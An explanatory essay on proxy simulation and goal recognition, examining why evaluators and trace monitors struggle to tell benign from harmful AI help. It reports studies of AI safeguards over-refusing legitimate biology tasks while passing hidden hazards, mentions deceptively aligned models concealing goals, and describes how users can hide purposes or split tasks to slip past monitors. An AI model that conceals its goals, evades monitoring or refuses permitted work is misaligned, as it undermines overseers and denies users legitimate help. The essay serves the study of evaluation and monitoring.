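# Proxy simulation and hidden goals: why evaluators struggle to tell benign from harmful AI assistance

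## What proxy simulation is and what evaluators must decide

A proxy simulation is a computer simulation of one situation, run to learn about another, unnamed situation that behaves similarly. The term comes from Kristen Menou's *Incremental AI Risks from Proxy-Simulations* (2023), which describes a possible misuse of AI systems for physics. An AI system helps to build and run the simulation without being told what the results are for. This makes the work of evaluators difficult, because they must judge whether the AI system's help served a benign or harmful goal and can usually see only the work itself. Evaluators may be people or other systems.

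### One program, many systems

In the narrow definition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a numerical simulation is a program that follows a mathematical model forward in small steps, approximating its equations to show numerically how a system changes over time. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using the technique just after the Second World War, and it has since spread to fields as different as astrophysics and epidemiology. People most often use it to make predictions.

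Heat flow shows why one program can serve many subjects. For a flat layer of material, the temperature T at depth x and time t obeys

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here α is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly a material evens out its temperature. It equals the material's thermal conductivity divided by the product of its density and its specific heat. A simple program cuts the layer into thin slices and, at each time step, moves every slice's temperature a fraction of the way towards the average of its two neighbours. If the size of the time step makes that fraction one half, a slice at 20 °C between neighbours at 180 °C and 20 °C goes to 60 °C. The program repeats this step thousands of times.

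Nothing in those instructions refers to a particular material. Olszewski's *From Baking a Cake to Solving the Schrödinger Equation* fitted a thermal diffusivity of about 0.28 square millimetres per second for moist sponge-cake batter. The figures for concrete in *Characterization of a vertical crack by means of local thermal analysis* (Inglese, Olmi and Scalbi, 2019) give about 0.53. That paper is about finding cracks, and it uses the same equation and the same commercial software for stainless steel, which has a diffusivity of about 3.6.

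One run of the program is enough for both the cake and the slab. Take a layer of batter 5 cm deep that starts at 20 °C, with both faces held at 180 °C. If α stays constant, the centre gets halfway, to 100 °C, after about 14 minutes. A concrete slab of the same thickness starts at 10 °C, with its faces held at 40 °C. Its centre gets halfway, to 25 °C, after about seven and a half minutes, because α is nearly twice as large. The temperature curve for the cake can therefore be used for the slab by relabelling the two axes.

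The correspondence holds only where the same equation describes both systems. Freshly poured concrete gives off heat as it sets, and the model in *From concrete mixture to structural design* (2023) has an extra term for that heat, so the cake program would model a setting slab incorrectly. The plain equation can also fail for real cakes. Olszewski first tried it on a deep, narrow cake and predicted a baking time of about 85 minutes, but the cake took 26. Batter loses moisture from its top surface, and in Olszewski's fit the diffusivity of dry batter is about a fifth of that of moist batter.

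So the plain program models a hardened slab fairly well but a cake poorly. An evaluator who knew about baking might wonder why a baker's program left out drying. That would be a weak clue, since many honest people start with too simple a model, as Olszewski did.

Scientists and engineers routinely and openly use such stand-ins. The chapter *Linear Systems and Review* in The Feynman Lectures on Physics describes a way to predict how badly a new car will shake on a bumpy road by building an electrical circuit that obeys the same equations. Inductances represent the wheels' inertia, capacitances represent the springs, and the engineer can try a different shock absorber by turning a dial. The University of Hawaii's lecture slides *Subsidence Mechanics* (2018) use heat flow as an analogue for the settling of ground because the two equations have the same form and heat is easier to grasp. An evaluator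 who treated every stand-in as suspicious would flag much ordinary teaching and engineering. A proxy simulation is different because the person requesting it doesn't mention the situation it stands in for.

### Menou's threat model

Menou's paper is a short threat model, a description of how somebody could do harm and what would make it possible. Menou argues that because a simulation tool built for one system also predicts others, a user can get a prediction without disclosing what it is for. AI systems that write and run simulations would make this kind of planning possible for people who could not otherwise do it. Menou concludes only that the risk from AI rises to the extent that people can conceal their goals in this way, which fits the word "incremental" in the title.

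Menou reported that the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, leading models of 2023, did not stop the paper's three highly idealised examples. Three examples can show that a safeguard can miss a case, but not how often it would or how many honest users a stricter safeguard would have turned away. Idealised examples also don't establish that the predictions would hold in a messier real situation, where an equation can fail to match what it describes, as with the cake that was ready an hour early.

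The result is limited evidence about current models because it concerns the safeguards of 2023. The repository record dates the paper to 28 December 2023, but Menou's *Publications* page lists it under October 2024, with an abstract that no longer names the three models and does not name newer ones. The same page summarises a companion evaluation from December 2023, in which GPT-4 failed most of a set of advanced computational physics problems, although about 40% of its solutions could plausibly have earned a passing grade. A request that got past the safeguards at that time might therefore still have returned bad physics, but current models may not share that weakness either.

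There seems to be no later test of the threat model and no published reply to it. Menou's list contains no follow-up. A page on the author's research themes, *Evaluations and Benchmarks for Physics Agents*, includes the safety of AI systems capable of science but no test of proxy simulation. Evidence on whether evaluators can recognise a hidden goal has to come from related work on requests with disguised purposes, tasks that users split into pieces, and models with their own goals.

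### Steps, stated purpose, goal and outcome

Someone might ask an AI system for the heat-flow program and mention a cake, but actually want to know when a garden slab will be warm enough to paint. An evaluator could be judging any of four things in this case.

| What the evaluator judges | In the example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The system writes the program, runs it and returns a temperature curve | In the record of the work |
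| Stated purpose | Baking a cake | In the user's words, if the user gives a purpose at all |
| Goal | Painting the slab at the right hour | In the user's mind, and perhaps in what the user does elsewhere |
| Outcome | The paint holds, or peels, or the user never opens the file | In the world, later |

People often treat these questions as one, asking only whether a request was "harmful", but their answers can differ. The person with the slab gave a false purpose but had a harmless goal. Firms do something similar when they avoid mentioning an unreleased product to a supplier. Discovering that a user hid something gives an evaluator a reason to look further, but it isn't yet evidence of harm.

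Outcomes are also an unreliable guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's warning that "the results of simulations are not automatically reliable". An engineer whose stated purpose is true and whose goal is good may break something by trusting a faulty simulation, while somebody with a harmful goal may get a useless answer and give up. An evaluator who considered only outcomes would judge the engineer more harshly than the would-be attacker.

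The steps are the easiest of the four to observe, but they are least informative when the work is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) discusses one such case, simulations in which language models play the members of a society. Policymakers can use them to test an intervention and look for side effects before adopting it. The same simulations could help somebody refine a method of manipulation or social control. The code might be identical in both uses, since the same steps can serve more than one goal.

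What an evaluator can judge also depends on when they must decide. Before the AI system answers, the evaluator has only the request, its stated purpose and whatever they know about the user. After the work is done, they can also examine the steps, but the user already has the results. The user's goal may become clear only in an investigation, and the evaluator may never learn the outcome. A decision to refuse help therefore rests on less evidence than a decision to close an account, though a wrong refusal usually does the user less harm.

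### Whose goal is hidden

In Menou's threat model, either a user hides the goal from the AI system, or the system hides its own goal from its user or developer. Menou calls such a system "deceptively aligned", meaning that it appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues a different goal.

The two cases could produce much the same records, because a heat-flow program with a misleading label is the same program whoever chose the label. But the evaluator is in a very different position in each case.

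When the user is hiding something, the AI system can be part of the defence by asking what the results are for, declining, or giving a more limited answer. The company that runs it may also have information about the account. But the company sees only the user's activity on its own service, and a user can split a task into smaller requests so that no single conversation contains all of it.

When a model is hiding something, both its account of its purpose and its judgement of whether the work is safe are in doubt. The user may be honest and may have asked for exactly the simulation the model ran. Developers have some advantages in studying a model that they lack with a human stranger. They can put the same model through the same situation many times with small changes, and they can study its training and internal workings. Success at revealing a hidden objective with these methods is not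 evidence that a filter will catch a dishonest user, or vice versa.

### Agents, traces and monitors

Much of the relevant research concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent given the heat-flow task might look up the properties of concrete, write the program, run it, correct an error and save a chart. A trace is the ordered record of this work, including the messages, tool calls and results. A monitor is a separate system that reads traces and flags suspicious ones, often for a person to check. Many monitors are language models with instructions about what to look for.

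Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Neither number means much without the other, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

A third number, the base rate, is the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose that 10 traces in 10,000 are harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags nine of the harmful traces and about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct. When harmful cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Stand-in modelling is common in science, and nothing suggests that more than a tiny part of it conceals a harmful goal.

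The numbers also depend on what counts as a harmful case. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tests monitors on whole traces, found that monitors handled refusals badly, flagging traces in which the agent had turned down a harmful request. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what it is for. The agent did nothing wrong and no harm followed, so the flag is false as a judgement of the steps or the outcome. But it may well be right as a judgement of the user's goal, which a company would want to know when deciding what to do about an account.

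Recall is particularly hard to measure for hidden goals, because somebody has to know which cases are harmful. Language models generated the traces in that benchmark, so the harmful ones came with labels. A company monitoring real traffic has no such labels. It can check the traces its monitor flagged and count the false alarms, but it can't count the proxy simulations that nobody flagged, because they remain unidentified in the logs among ordinary engineering work.

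## Why the same steps can serve different goals

An evaluator who reads a trace to work out what the user wanted is doing what AI researchers call goal recognition, which means inferring a goal from some of the actions taken toward it. This is the reverse of planning, where a program starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) defines the problem by a set of possible goals, a sequence of observed actions, the starting situation, and what each action changes. The solution is a probability for each possible goal.

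Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, give an example with lettered blocks. A builder is making a tower that will read RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The builder takes D off B and puts it on the table, then takes E off A and puts it on D. SAD now looks unlikely, since E would have to come off again, but E on D is the lower part of both RED and BED. The builder then picks up R and puts it on E. An observer who sees all six actions can easily name the word, but one who misses the last action can't be sure.

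### Weighing goals with Bayes' rule

Ramírez and Geffner calculate the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(G | O) = α P(O | G) P(G)

P(G), the prior, is the probability of goal G before the observer sees anything. P(O | G), the likelihood, is the probability of the observed actions O if G is the goal. The constant α makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

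With only two goals, odds are easier to work with. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's likelihood under one goal divided by its likelihood under the other. Suppose a cook is equally likely to be making soup or an omelette, and 90% of soup-makers chop an onion but 30% of omelette-makers do. Seeing the cook chop an onion gives a ratio of 3, so the odds of soup go from 1:1 to 3:1 and its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

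If soup-makers and omelette-makers are equally likely to wash their hands, seeing the cook do so gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the observer's belief unchanged. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help, because a hundred ratios of 1 still multiply to 1. A trace can therefore be long and detailed without helping an evaluator infer the goal.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal must become apparent. The paper calls a sequence of steps "non-distinctive" if best possible plans for at least two goals can begin with it. Worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such sequence. The definition assumes that agents always follow a best possible plan, actions have predictable results, and the observer sees everything.

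In a simple example, an office corridor runs for five steps and then forks. A boiler room is three steps down the left branch, and a canteen is three steps down the right. One person in 1,000 is going to the boiler room, and everyone else is going to the canteen. Everybody walks the first five steps identically, so each of those steps has a likelihood ratio of 1. After five of the eight steps, the probability that a given walker is going to the boiler room is still 1 in 1,000. On step six the walker turns, and the probability becomes either 0 or 1. Worst-case distinctiveness is 5, and an observer who wants to stop somebody reaching the boiler room has two steps left to do it.

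Now suppose the walkers and the observer stay the same, but the building changes so that the fork comes after one step and each branch is seven steps long. The walk still takes eight steps and the prior is still 1 in 1,000, but worst-case distinctiveness is 1. The observer knows the destination at step two, with six steps left.

Keren and colleagues studied changes to the building. In their main example, airport passengers can walk four steps before they have to turn towards domestic or international flights, and a single well-placed barrier reduces that to zero. Such changes don't always work so well. The researchers required that no barrier lengthen anyone's shortest route. Given half an hour per problem, their faster search method found an improvement in 47% of one set of grid puzzles, but in only 9% of the block-stacking problems.

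The measure describes the worst case, so an agent may reveal its goal much sooner. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) uses a grid in which a robot can move up four times without revealing which of two corners is its goal. It can also take an equally short route that starts with a sideways move and reveals its goal immediately. For an evaluator, a high value means only that some traces may be uninformative for a long time.

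### The argument, premise by premise

The case for thinking that steps can't reveal a goal can be set out as follows:

1. The evaluator sees only the steps.
2. The steps are equally likely whether the goal is benign or harmful.
3. Evidence that is equally likely under two goals doesn't change the odds between them.
4. Therefore the steps can't settle which goal the person or model had.

The argument is valid, since the third line follows from the premises by Bayes' rule. Whether the evaluator sees only the steps depends on what else a company knows about the user, such as the account's history. The claim that the steps are equally likely under both goals assumes much more than it seems to.

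A step can be compatible with two goals and still favour one of them, so a high worst-case distinctiveness doesn't establish that an agent's early steps reveal nothing about its goal. Ramírez and Geffner show this with an agent on a grid that can move only up, down, left or right. It has three possible goals: M is directly above it, L is above and to the left, and R is above and to the right. If the agent moves up, it begins a shortest route to all three, so a method that only checks compatibility can't distinguish between them. But the move favours M, because an agent heading for L or R could just as well have moved sideways first, while one heading for M would have lost time by doing so.

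Their formula turns this into numbers by comparing costs:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

Here Δ is the lowest cost of a plan for G that includes the observed actions, minus the lowest cost of one that doesn't. The constant β sets how strongly agents prefer lower-cost plans. For M, avoiding the upward move takes two extra steps, so Δ is −2, while for L and R it is 0. With β set to 1 and equal priors, the single upward move raises the probability of M from 33% to about 47% and lowers the others to about 27% each.

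The heat-flow program from the cake example has a likelihood ratio very close to 1, because somebody interested in a concrete slab needs the same equation and the same loop as a baker. The context around the program may be more informative. A baker might go on to ask about a smaller tin or a cooler oven, and would eventually notice that the predicted baking time was wrong, while somebody interested in a slab would have no reason to care about baking.

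However, the step that most clearly separates the two plans is relabelling the axes, and the user can do that on paper after the AI system has finished, where the evaluator can't see it. This makes proxy simulation harder than most goal recognition problems, in which an observer who waits long enough will see the agent reach its goal. The argument is strongest when the AI system does only the work that both plans share, and it weakens with each choice that only one of the goals would explain.

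### Several routes to one goal

Even if two plans diverge within the trace, an evaluator has to see the steps that differ and recognise what they mean. This is harder because there are usually several plans for the same goal. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five different plans for building the same tower of blocks and hid half of the actions in each. A leading recognition method identified the tower from only one of the five. That method uses landmarks, which are actions or conditions that every plan for a goal must include, and scores each goal by how many of its landmarks have appeared.

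Abdelwahed and colleagues then repeated the test on a larger set of problems and counted a goal as recognised only if the method could identify it from every plan that led to it. The average precision, the share of the method's chosen goals that were correct, was 13% when it saw a tenth of the actions, 54% when it saw half and 93% when it saw all of them. The method had looked better on earlier test sets because each set contained patterns specific to the planning program that produced it. Tests of monitors could have a similar weakness if all their harmful traces came from one source.

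Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that their formula also handles multiple routes to a goal imperfectly. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observed actions, those actions should have a likelihood of about one in four. The formula gives them one in two, because it compares only the best plan that fits the actions with the best plan that doesn't, without counting how many other plans are equally good.

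### People who take detours

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) points out that methods that compare costs assume the observed agent is rational. But people wander and make mistakes. In an example from *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), a cook making soup picks up an onion, chops it, and then picks up a plate before going back to the soup. An observer who assumes every action must serve the goal would rule out soup after seeing the plate. A probabilistic method gives the odd action a low likelihood and keeps soup as a possible goal.

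Ramírez and Geffner tested this with a meandering walk across a grid with six possible destinations. The walk doesn't match a shortest route to any of them, so their earlier, stricter method would have rejected all six. The probabilistic version ranks three wrong destinations highest up to step three and two others highest after step seven. The true destination stands out only after step eleven.

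Each step is weaker evidence of a person's goal when people can make mistakes. In the corridor with the late fork, if one in 50 of the people going to lunch turns the wrong way, then out of 1,000 people, about 20 are lost and one is going to the boiler room. Turning toward the boiler room proved the goal when nobody made mistakes, but now the probability that someone who turns that way means to go there is only 1 in 21. If half of the lost people notice and turn back at each of the next two steps, about five of them still reach the boiler room, so the probability is only about one in six even for someone at the door.

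Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, argue that people often deviate from optimal behaviour in systematic ways. They may overvalue a reward that is close at hand, for instance. An observer with a good model of human behaviour can build these predictable mistakes into the likelihoods, which makes goals easier to infer. Kasumba and colleagues calculate worst-case distinctiveness for a given model of behaviour, including models trained on human data. In their experiments with people, the redesigned environments made goals easier to recognise. Their tests used simple grids and a cooking game, mostly with two possible goals. Nobody has a comparable model of how people with harmful goals use AI systems.

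Some agents also take detours deliberately, and *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* covers these as well as agents that are naively inefficient. Detours can greatly increase worst-case distinctiveness. If people in the corridor may take up to 12 steps and may turn back, somebody can walk two steps towards the canteen, return to the fork and still reach the boiler room within the limit. An observer may then be unable to tell the person's goal for nine steps, which is longer than the whole direct walk.

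A mismatch between the steps and the stated purpose is ambiguous evidence. Keren and colleagues prove that once an observer has seen more steps than the worst-case distinctiveness, at most one goal on the list still fits. If none fits, the agent may be clumsy or evasive, or may have a goal the observer never considered.

### Goals that nobody listed

Goal recognition normally starts from a complete list of possible goals. The definitions used by Pereira and colleagues and in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) both require the true goal to be on that list. An evaluator of AI assistance has no complete list. If the evaluator considers only cakes and slabs, but the user wants to know how quickly a frozen fish will thaw, Bayes' rule will still divide 100% of the probability between cakes and slabs.

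Sorting all goals into "benign" and "harmful" makes the list complete, but nobody can say how likely a step would be under "some harmful goal" without deciding which harmful goals that includes and how common each one is. The likelihood is an average over many specific goals, and the evaluator may never have thought of most of them. A step that doesn't help distinguish between the goals the evaluator considered might still be quite informative about one they missed.

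*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied how people infer a goal without a list of possible goals. In the experiment, 100 participants watched somebody stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled, which could be almost any English word of three to eight letters. Each round had nine to eleven blocks, which could spell about 150 to 800 words. In the paper's model, the observer thinks of a few words that the blocks stacked so far suggest, then drops any that would make the builder's moves irrational. For example, an observer who sees the letter I on top of N and K thinks of "pink". If the builder then puts T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because anyone spelling it would have to take the T off again.

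Participants' guesses resembled this model more than a full calculation over every possible word, and the closest match was a version that tracked only two candidates. The difference was modest, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the full calculation. When the first few moves suggested a plausible but wrong word, people tended to hold on to it, and the model showed the same tendency. A person reviewing a trace labelled as a cake may do the same, especially if they read the label first.

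### Evidence that evaluators fail to use

A difference in likelihood helps only an evaluator who can use it. Many monitors are language models, so it matters how well such models recognise goals when the evidence is there. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models standard planning problems, averaging about 14 possible goals each, and varied how many of the agent's actions the models saw. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model ranked highest.

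| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

The landmark method's score shows that the complete plans nearly always contained enough evidence to identify the goal. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing ten times as many actions. It sometimes named a relevant block in its explanation but ignored it when scoring the goals, and it tended to favour whichever goal came first on the list. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with published weights, made good use of the extra evidence. Its apparent lead with 10% of the actions is partly an effect of the scoring, since it hedged by naming nearly five goals on average.

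The models had to give their scores before their explanations, which may have lowered some models' performance, and newer models may well do better. The conditions were also favourable for any recogniser, with a complete list of goals, accurate observations and no attempt to mislead. The results don't measure how well a monitor would detect a proxy simulation, but they do show that an evaluator's failure to identify the goal doesn't mean the steps contained no evidence of it. A test of monitors needs an independent measure of how much the steps reveal, as the landmark method provides here, before a failure can support the argument above.

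### What a program does and why somebody wants it

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, draw a different argument for the limits of evaluation from the theory of computation. They consider a filter that must decide whether to permit a program based on what it would do when run. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

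The reason is the halting problem. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program ever prints a baking time. Take any other program, and write a new one that runs it silently and prints a baking time if it finishes. Applying the procedure to the new program would then determine whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the baking-time detector can't exist either.

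This result is about all programs at once and doesn't imply that any particular program is hard to judge. The heat-flow program repeats a simple calculation a fixed number of times and stops, so a competent reader can see exactly what it does. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory and work with inputs and outputs of limited length. A machine with finite memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle somebody could check every case. In practice there are far too many states to check, and Glukhov and colleagues point to the long struggle to detect malicious software as a sign that verifying behaviour is hard in general.

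So Rice's theorem supports the modest conclusion that we should expect no filter to judge every program's behaviour correctly. It has little bearing on proxy simulation, which can work even when everyone understands what the program does. An evaluator could know the temperature of every slice at every moment of the heat-flow simulation and still not know whether the user has a cake or a slab.

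## How stated purpose and wording affect the judgement

When the steps don't reveal the goal, an evaluator will look at the words around the request, which are often the only evidence of its purpose. They help a great deal if the user is honest, but a dishonest user can write the same words.

### What a stated purpose is worth

Suppose somebody asks an AI system for full solutions to a page of school algebra problems. A teacher might want an answer key, and a pupil might want to copy out the homework. If an honest user adds "I'm making an answer key for my class", the purpose is clear, and the system can also give a better answer, for instance by adding a marking scheme.

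Suppose that 1,000 people make this request, of whom 900 are teachers and 100 are pupils who intend to cheat, and that 60% of the teachers mention their class. If only 6% of the pupils pretend to be teachers, then 540 teachers and 6 pupils make the claim. About 1% of the people who make it are cheats, compared with 10% of everyone who makes the request. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a teacher, because teachers are 10 times as likely as pupils to make it. But if pupils make the claim as often as teachers do, 540 teachers and 60 pupils make it, and 10% of them are cheats.

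Pupils are likely to claim often that they are teachers once they learn that the AI system helps only teachers, because the claim takes just one sentence to type. A stated purpose is therefore most reliable when the user gains nothing by stating it.

An admission of harmful intent is much stronger evidence than a claim to have a harmless purpose. Hardly any teacher would write that they want to cheat on their homework, so an evaluator can usually believe someone who does. In a proxy simulation, though, the evaluator won't get such an admission. The lack of a stated purpose means little, since most people don't explain why they want something.

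### One task with three purposes

To find out whether a model takes purpose into account, a tester has to change the purpose and keep everything else the same. If the harmful requests in a test are also longer or more technical than the harmless ones, a model may be reacting to length or vocabulary instead. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 matched-intent sets to avoid this problem. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. In the algebra example, the benign version would mention the teacher's class, the malicious version would say the user wants to cheat, and the dual-use version would just ask for the solutions.

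The researchers started mostly from unsafe prompts in an existing dataset and reduced each one to a neutral description of the task. GPT-5.4 wrote the three versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they matched in subject, type of help and level of detail. The sets cover seven kinds of harm, such as fraud and the misuse of private data, and six kinds of task, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting. Four computer science students reviewed the sets and judged that the versions in every set shared a topic, and that 97.8% of the dual-use prompts had both plausible benign and malicious uses.

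Uppaal and colleagues gave the prompts to 20 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer for harm and helpfulness. The harm grade became a safety score S, which is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The helpfulness grade became a number H between 0 and 1, and the two together gave the answer's utility:

U = S × H

An unsafe answer has a utility of zero, however helpful it is. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because few answers to a malicious request can be both safe and useful. But the average for dual-use prompts was still only 0.48. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. So most of the utility lost on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers, and little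 came from excessive caution.

The models rarely refused a dual-use prompt outright. A little over half of their answers turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, and the grader marked 19% of these answers unsafe. Another 22% stayed on the original topic but kept to generalities. The grader marked 58% of those unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for answers that did what the user asked. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. However, the models may have kept to generalities on the riskiest prompts, in which case the prompts, rather than the vagueness, could explain the high rate of unsafe answers.

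The paraphrases tested whether wording alone could change the result. For each task, a model answered five dual-use prompts with the same meaning. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of the sets and all five were unsafe in 21%. In another 25%, some answers were safe and others unsafe, even though the task and apparent purpose stayed the same.

Uppaal and colleagues also looked for the cause of the unsafe answers. They showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal would be appropriate. Sometimes the model chose an unrestricted answer, which suggests it hadn't recognised the risk. At other times it chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had answered unsafely when simply asked for help. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4 more often recognised the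 risk but answered unsafely anyway.

OpenSafeIntent tests how models respond to the purpose a prompt suggests. Its malicious prompts make their purpose clear, but a user hiding a harmful purpose would send the benign version, for which the correct response is full help. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still help every user who lies convincingly.

### How a good average hides failures

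Uppaal and colleagues report safety in two ways. Mean Safety is the share of all answers that are safe. Triplet Safety is the share of sets in which the benign, dual-use and malicious versions all get a safe answer. For N sets:

Mean Safety = (1/3N) Σ (S_benign + S_dual-use + S_malicious)

Triplet Safety = (1/N) Σ (S_benign × S_dual-use × S_malicious)

Suppose two models each answer three versions of three tasks, and each gives three unsafe answers out of nine. Both have a Mean Safety of 67%. The first model's unsafe answers are all on one task, so it answers every version of the other two safely and its Triplet Safety is also 67%. The second model gives one unsafe answer on each task, so its Triplet Safety is zero.

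With a Mean Safety of 90%, Triplet Safety can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how the unsafe answers are spread across tasks. The 20 models scored lower on Triplet Safety, as expected, because it can never be higher than Mean Safety. Differences between models with similar averages are more informative. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had comparable Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety, so the smaller model's unsafe answers must have been spread over more tasks.

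An average describes what happens to a request picked at random, but people who want a particular answer choose their wording deliberately and may try again if the first attempt fails. How well a task is protected against them therefore depends on its least protected version.

### Judges that disagree

These scores depend on judging which answers are safe, which is hardest for dual-use prompts. Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader with the four students on 120 prompts, all answered by one model. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader differed from the students' average by 0.17 on benign prompts and 0.21 on malicious ones, but by 0.78 on dual-use ones. A single student differed from the other three by 0.56 on the dual-use prompts. The grader mostly erred by being too lenient, so the true rate of unsafe dual-use answers may be higher than reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also among the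 models it graded.

A different grader might have given quite different results. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to sort the same requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. About 300 of the requests concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another 56 concerned plainly harmful subjects such as violence.

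| Judge | Regulated-field requests labelled safe | Labelled dual-use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 16.2% |
| Command-A | 75.3% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12.7% | 58.8% |

The judges were much closer on the plainly harmful requests, and each called fewer than 10% of them safe.

The judges also rated whether a model's answers were safe. For the English answers about regulated fields, they agreed 74% of the time, which sounds respectable. But two judges who each call 90% of answers safe, at random, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

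α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was −0.04 for the answers about regulated fields and 0.60 for the plainly harmful subjects, where the judges agreed 92% of the time.

The judges disagreed partly because they applied different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, labelled most of the regulated-field answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Other disagreements came from inconsistency, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an answer safe in English but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels for comparison, so their results don't show which judge was right. Several of the judges were also small or old models, and stronger ones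 may agree more.

The choice of judge can therefore change what a refusal on a benchmark seems to show. A model that refuses half the requests is plainly overcautious if Llama labels them, but may look prudent if Gemma does. Human checks on the prompts, like those for OpenSafeIntent, reduce this problem, but the safety ratings of the answers still depend on the grader.

Grading errors also add up when a score requires several answers to be safe. Suppose a grader randomly marks 5% of a perfectly safe model's answers as unsafe. The model's Mean Safety will be 95%, but its Triplet Safety will be about 86%. If each set has five paraphrases, about 23% of sets will appear to mix safe and unsafe answers. A lenient grader can also make a completely unsafe set look mixed by passing some of its answers. Grading errors may therefore account for some of the 25% of sets that are mixed in OpenSafeIntent,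 though nobody has measured how many.

### When alarming words and real hazards come apart

In technical work, both the stated purpose and the vocabulary can mislead an evaluator. A filter that looks for alarming words would stop a recipe for "death by chocolate" but pass an ingredient list that includes peanuts, even if a guest has a serious allergy. Somebody has to know what the ingredients do and who will eat them to notice that danger.

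*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in biology with 107 tasks written by 14 experts. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research and often contain words that sound dangerous. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional and sound like ordinary research, but each conceals a hazard that becomes clear only through analysis. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent.

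Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, a separate safeguard that can block a request before the model processes it. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

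Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals follow the wording of a request more than the underlying biology. They note that configurations that often refused one set of requests also often refused the other, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation alone is weak support, because a strict provider would refuse more of both sets whatever its method. The better evidence is that refusals were more common where the wording was alarming than where the hazard was real.

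However, the experts deliberately chose tasks whose wording didn't match their hazard, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal use. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal system would accept every Routine task. Some of those tasks are dual-use, and providers may reasonably differ on how much risk to accept.

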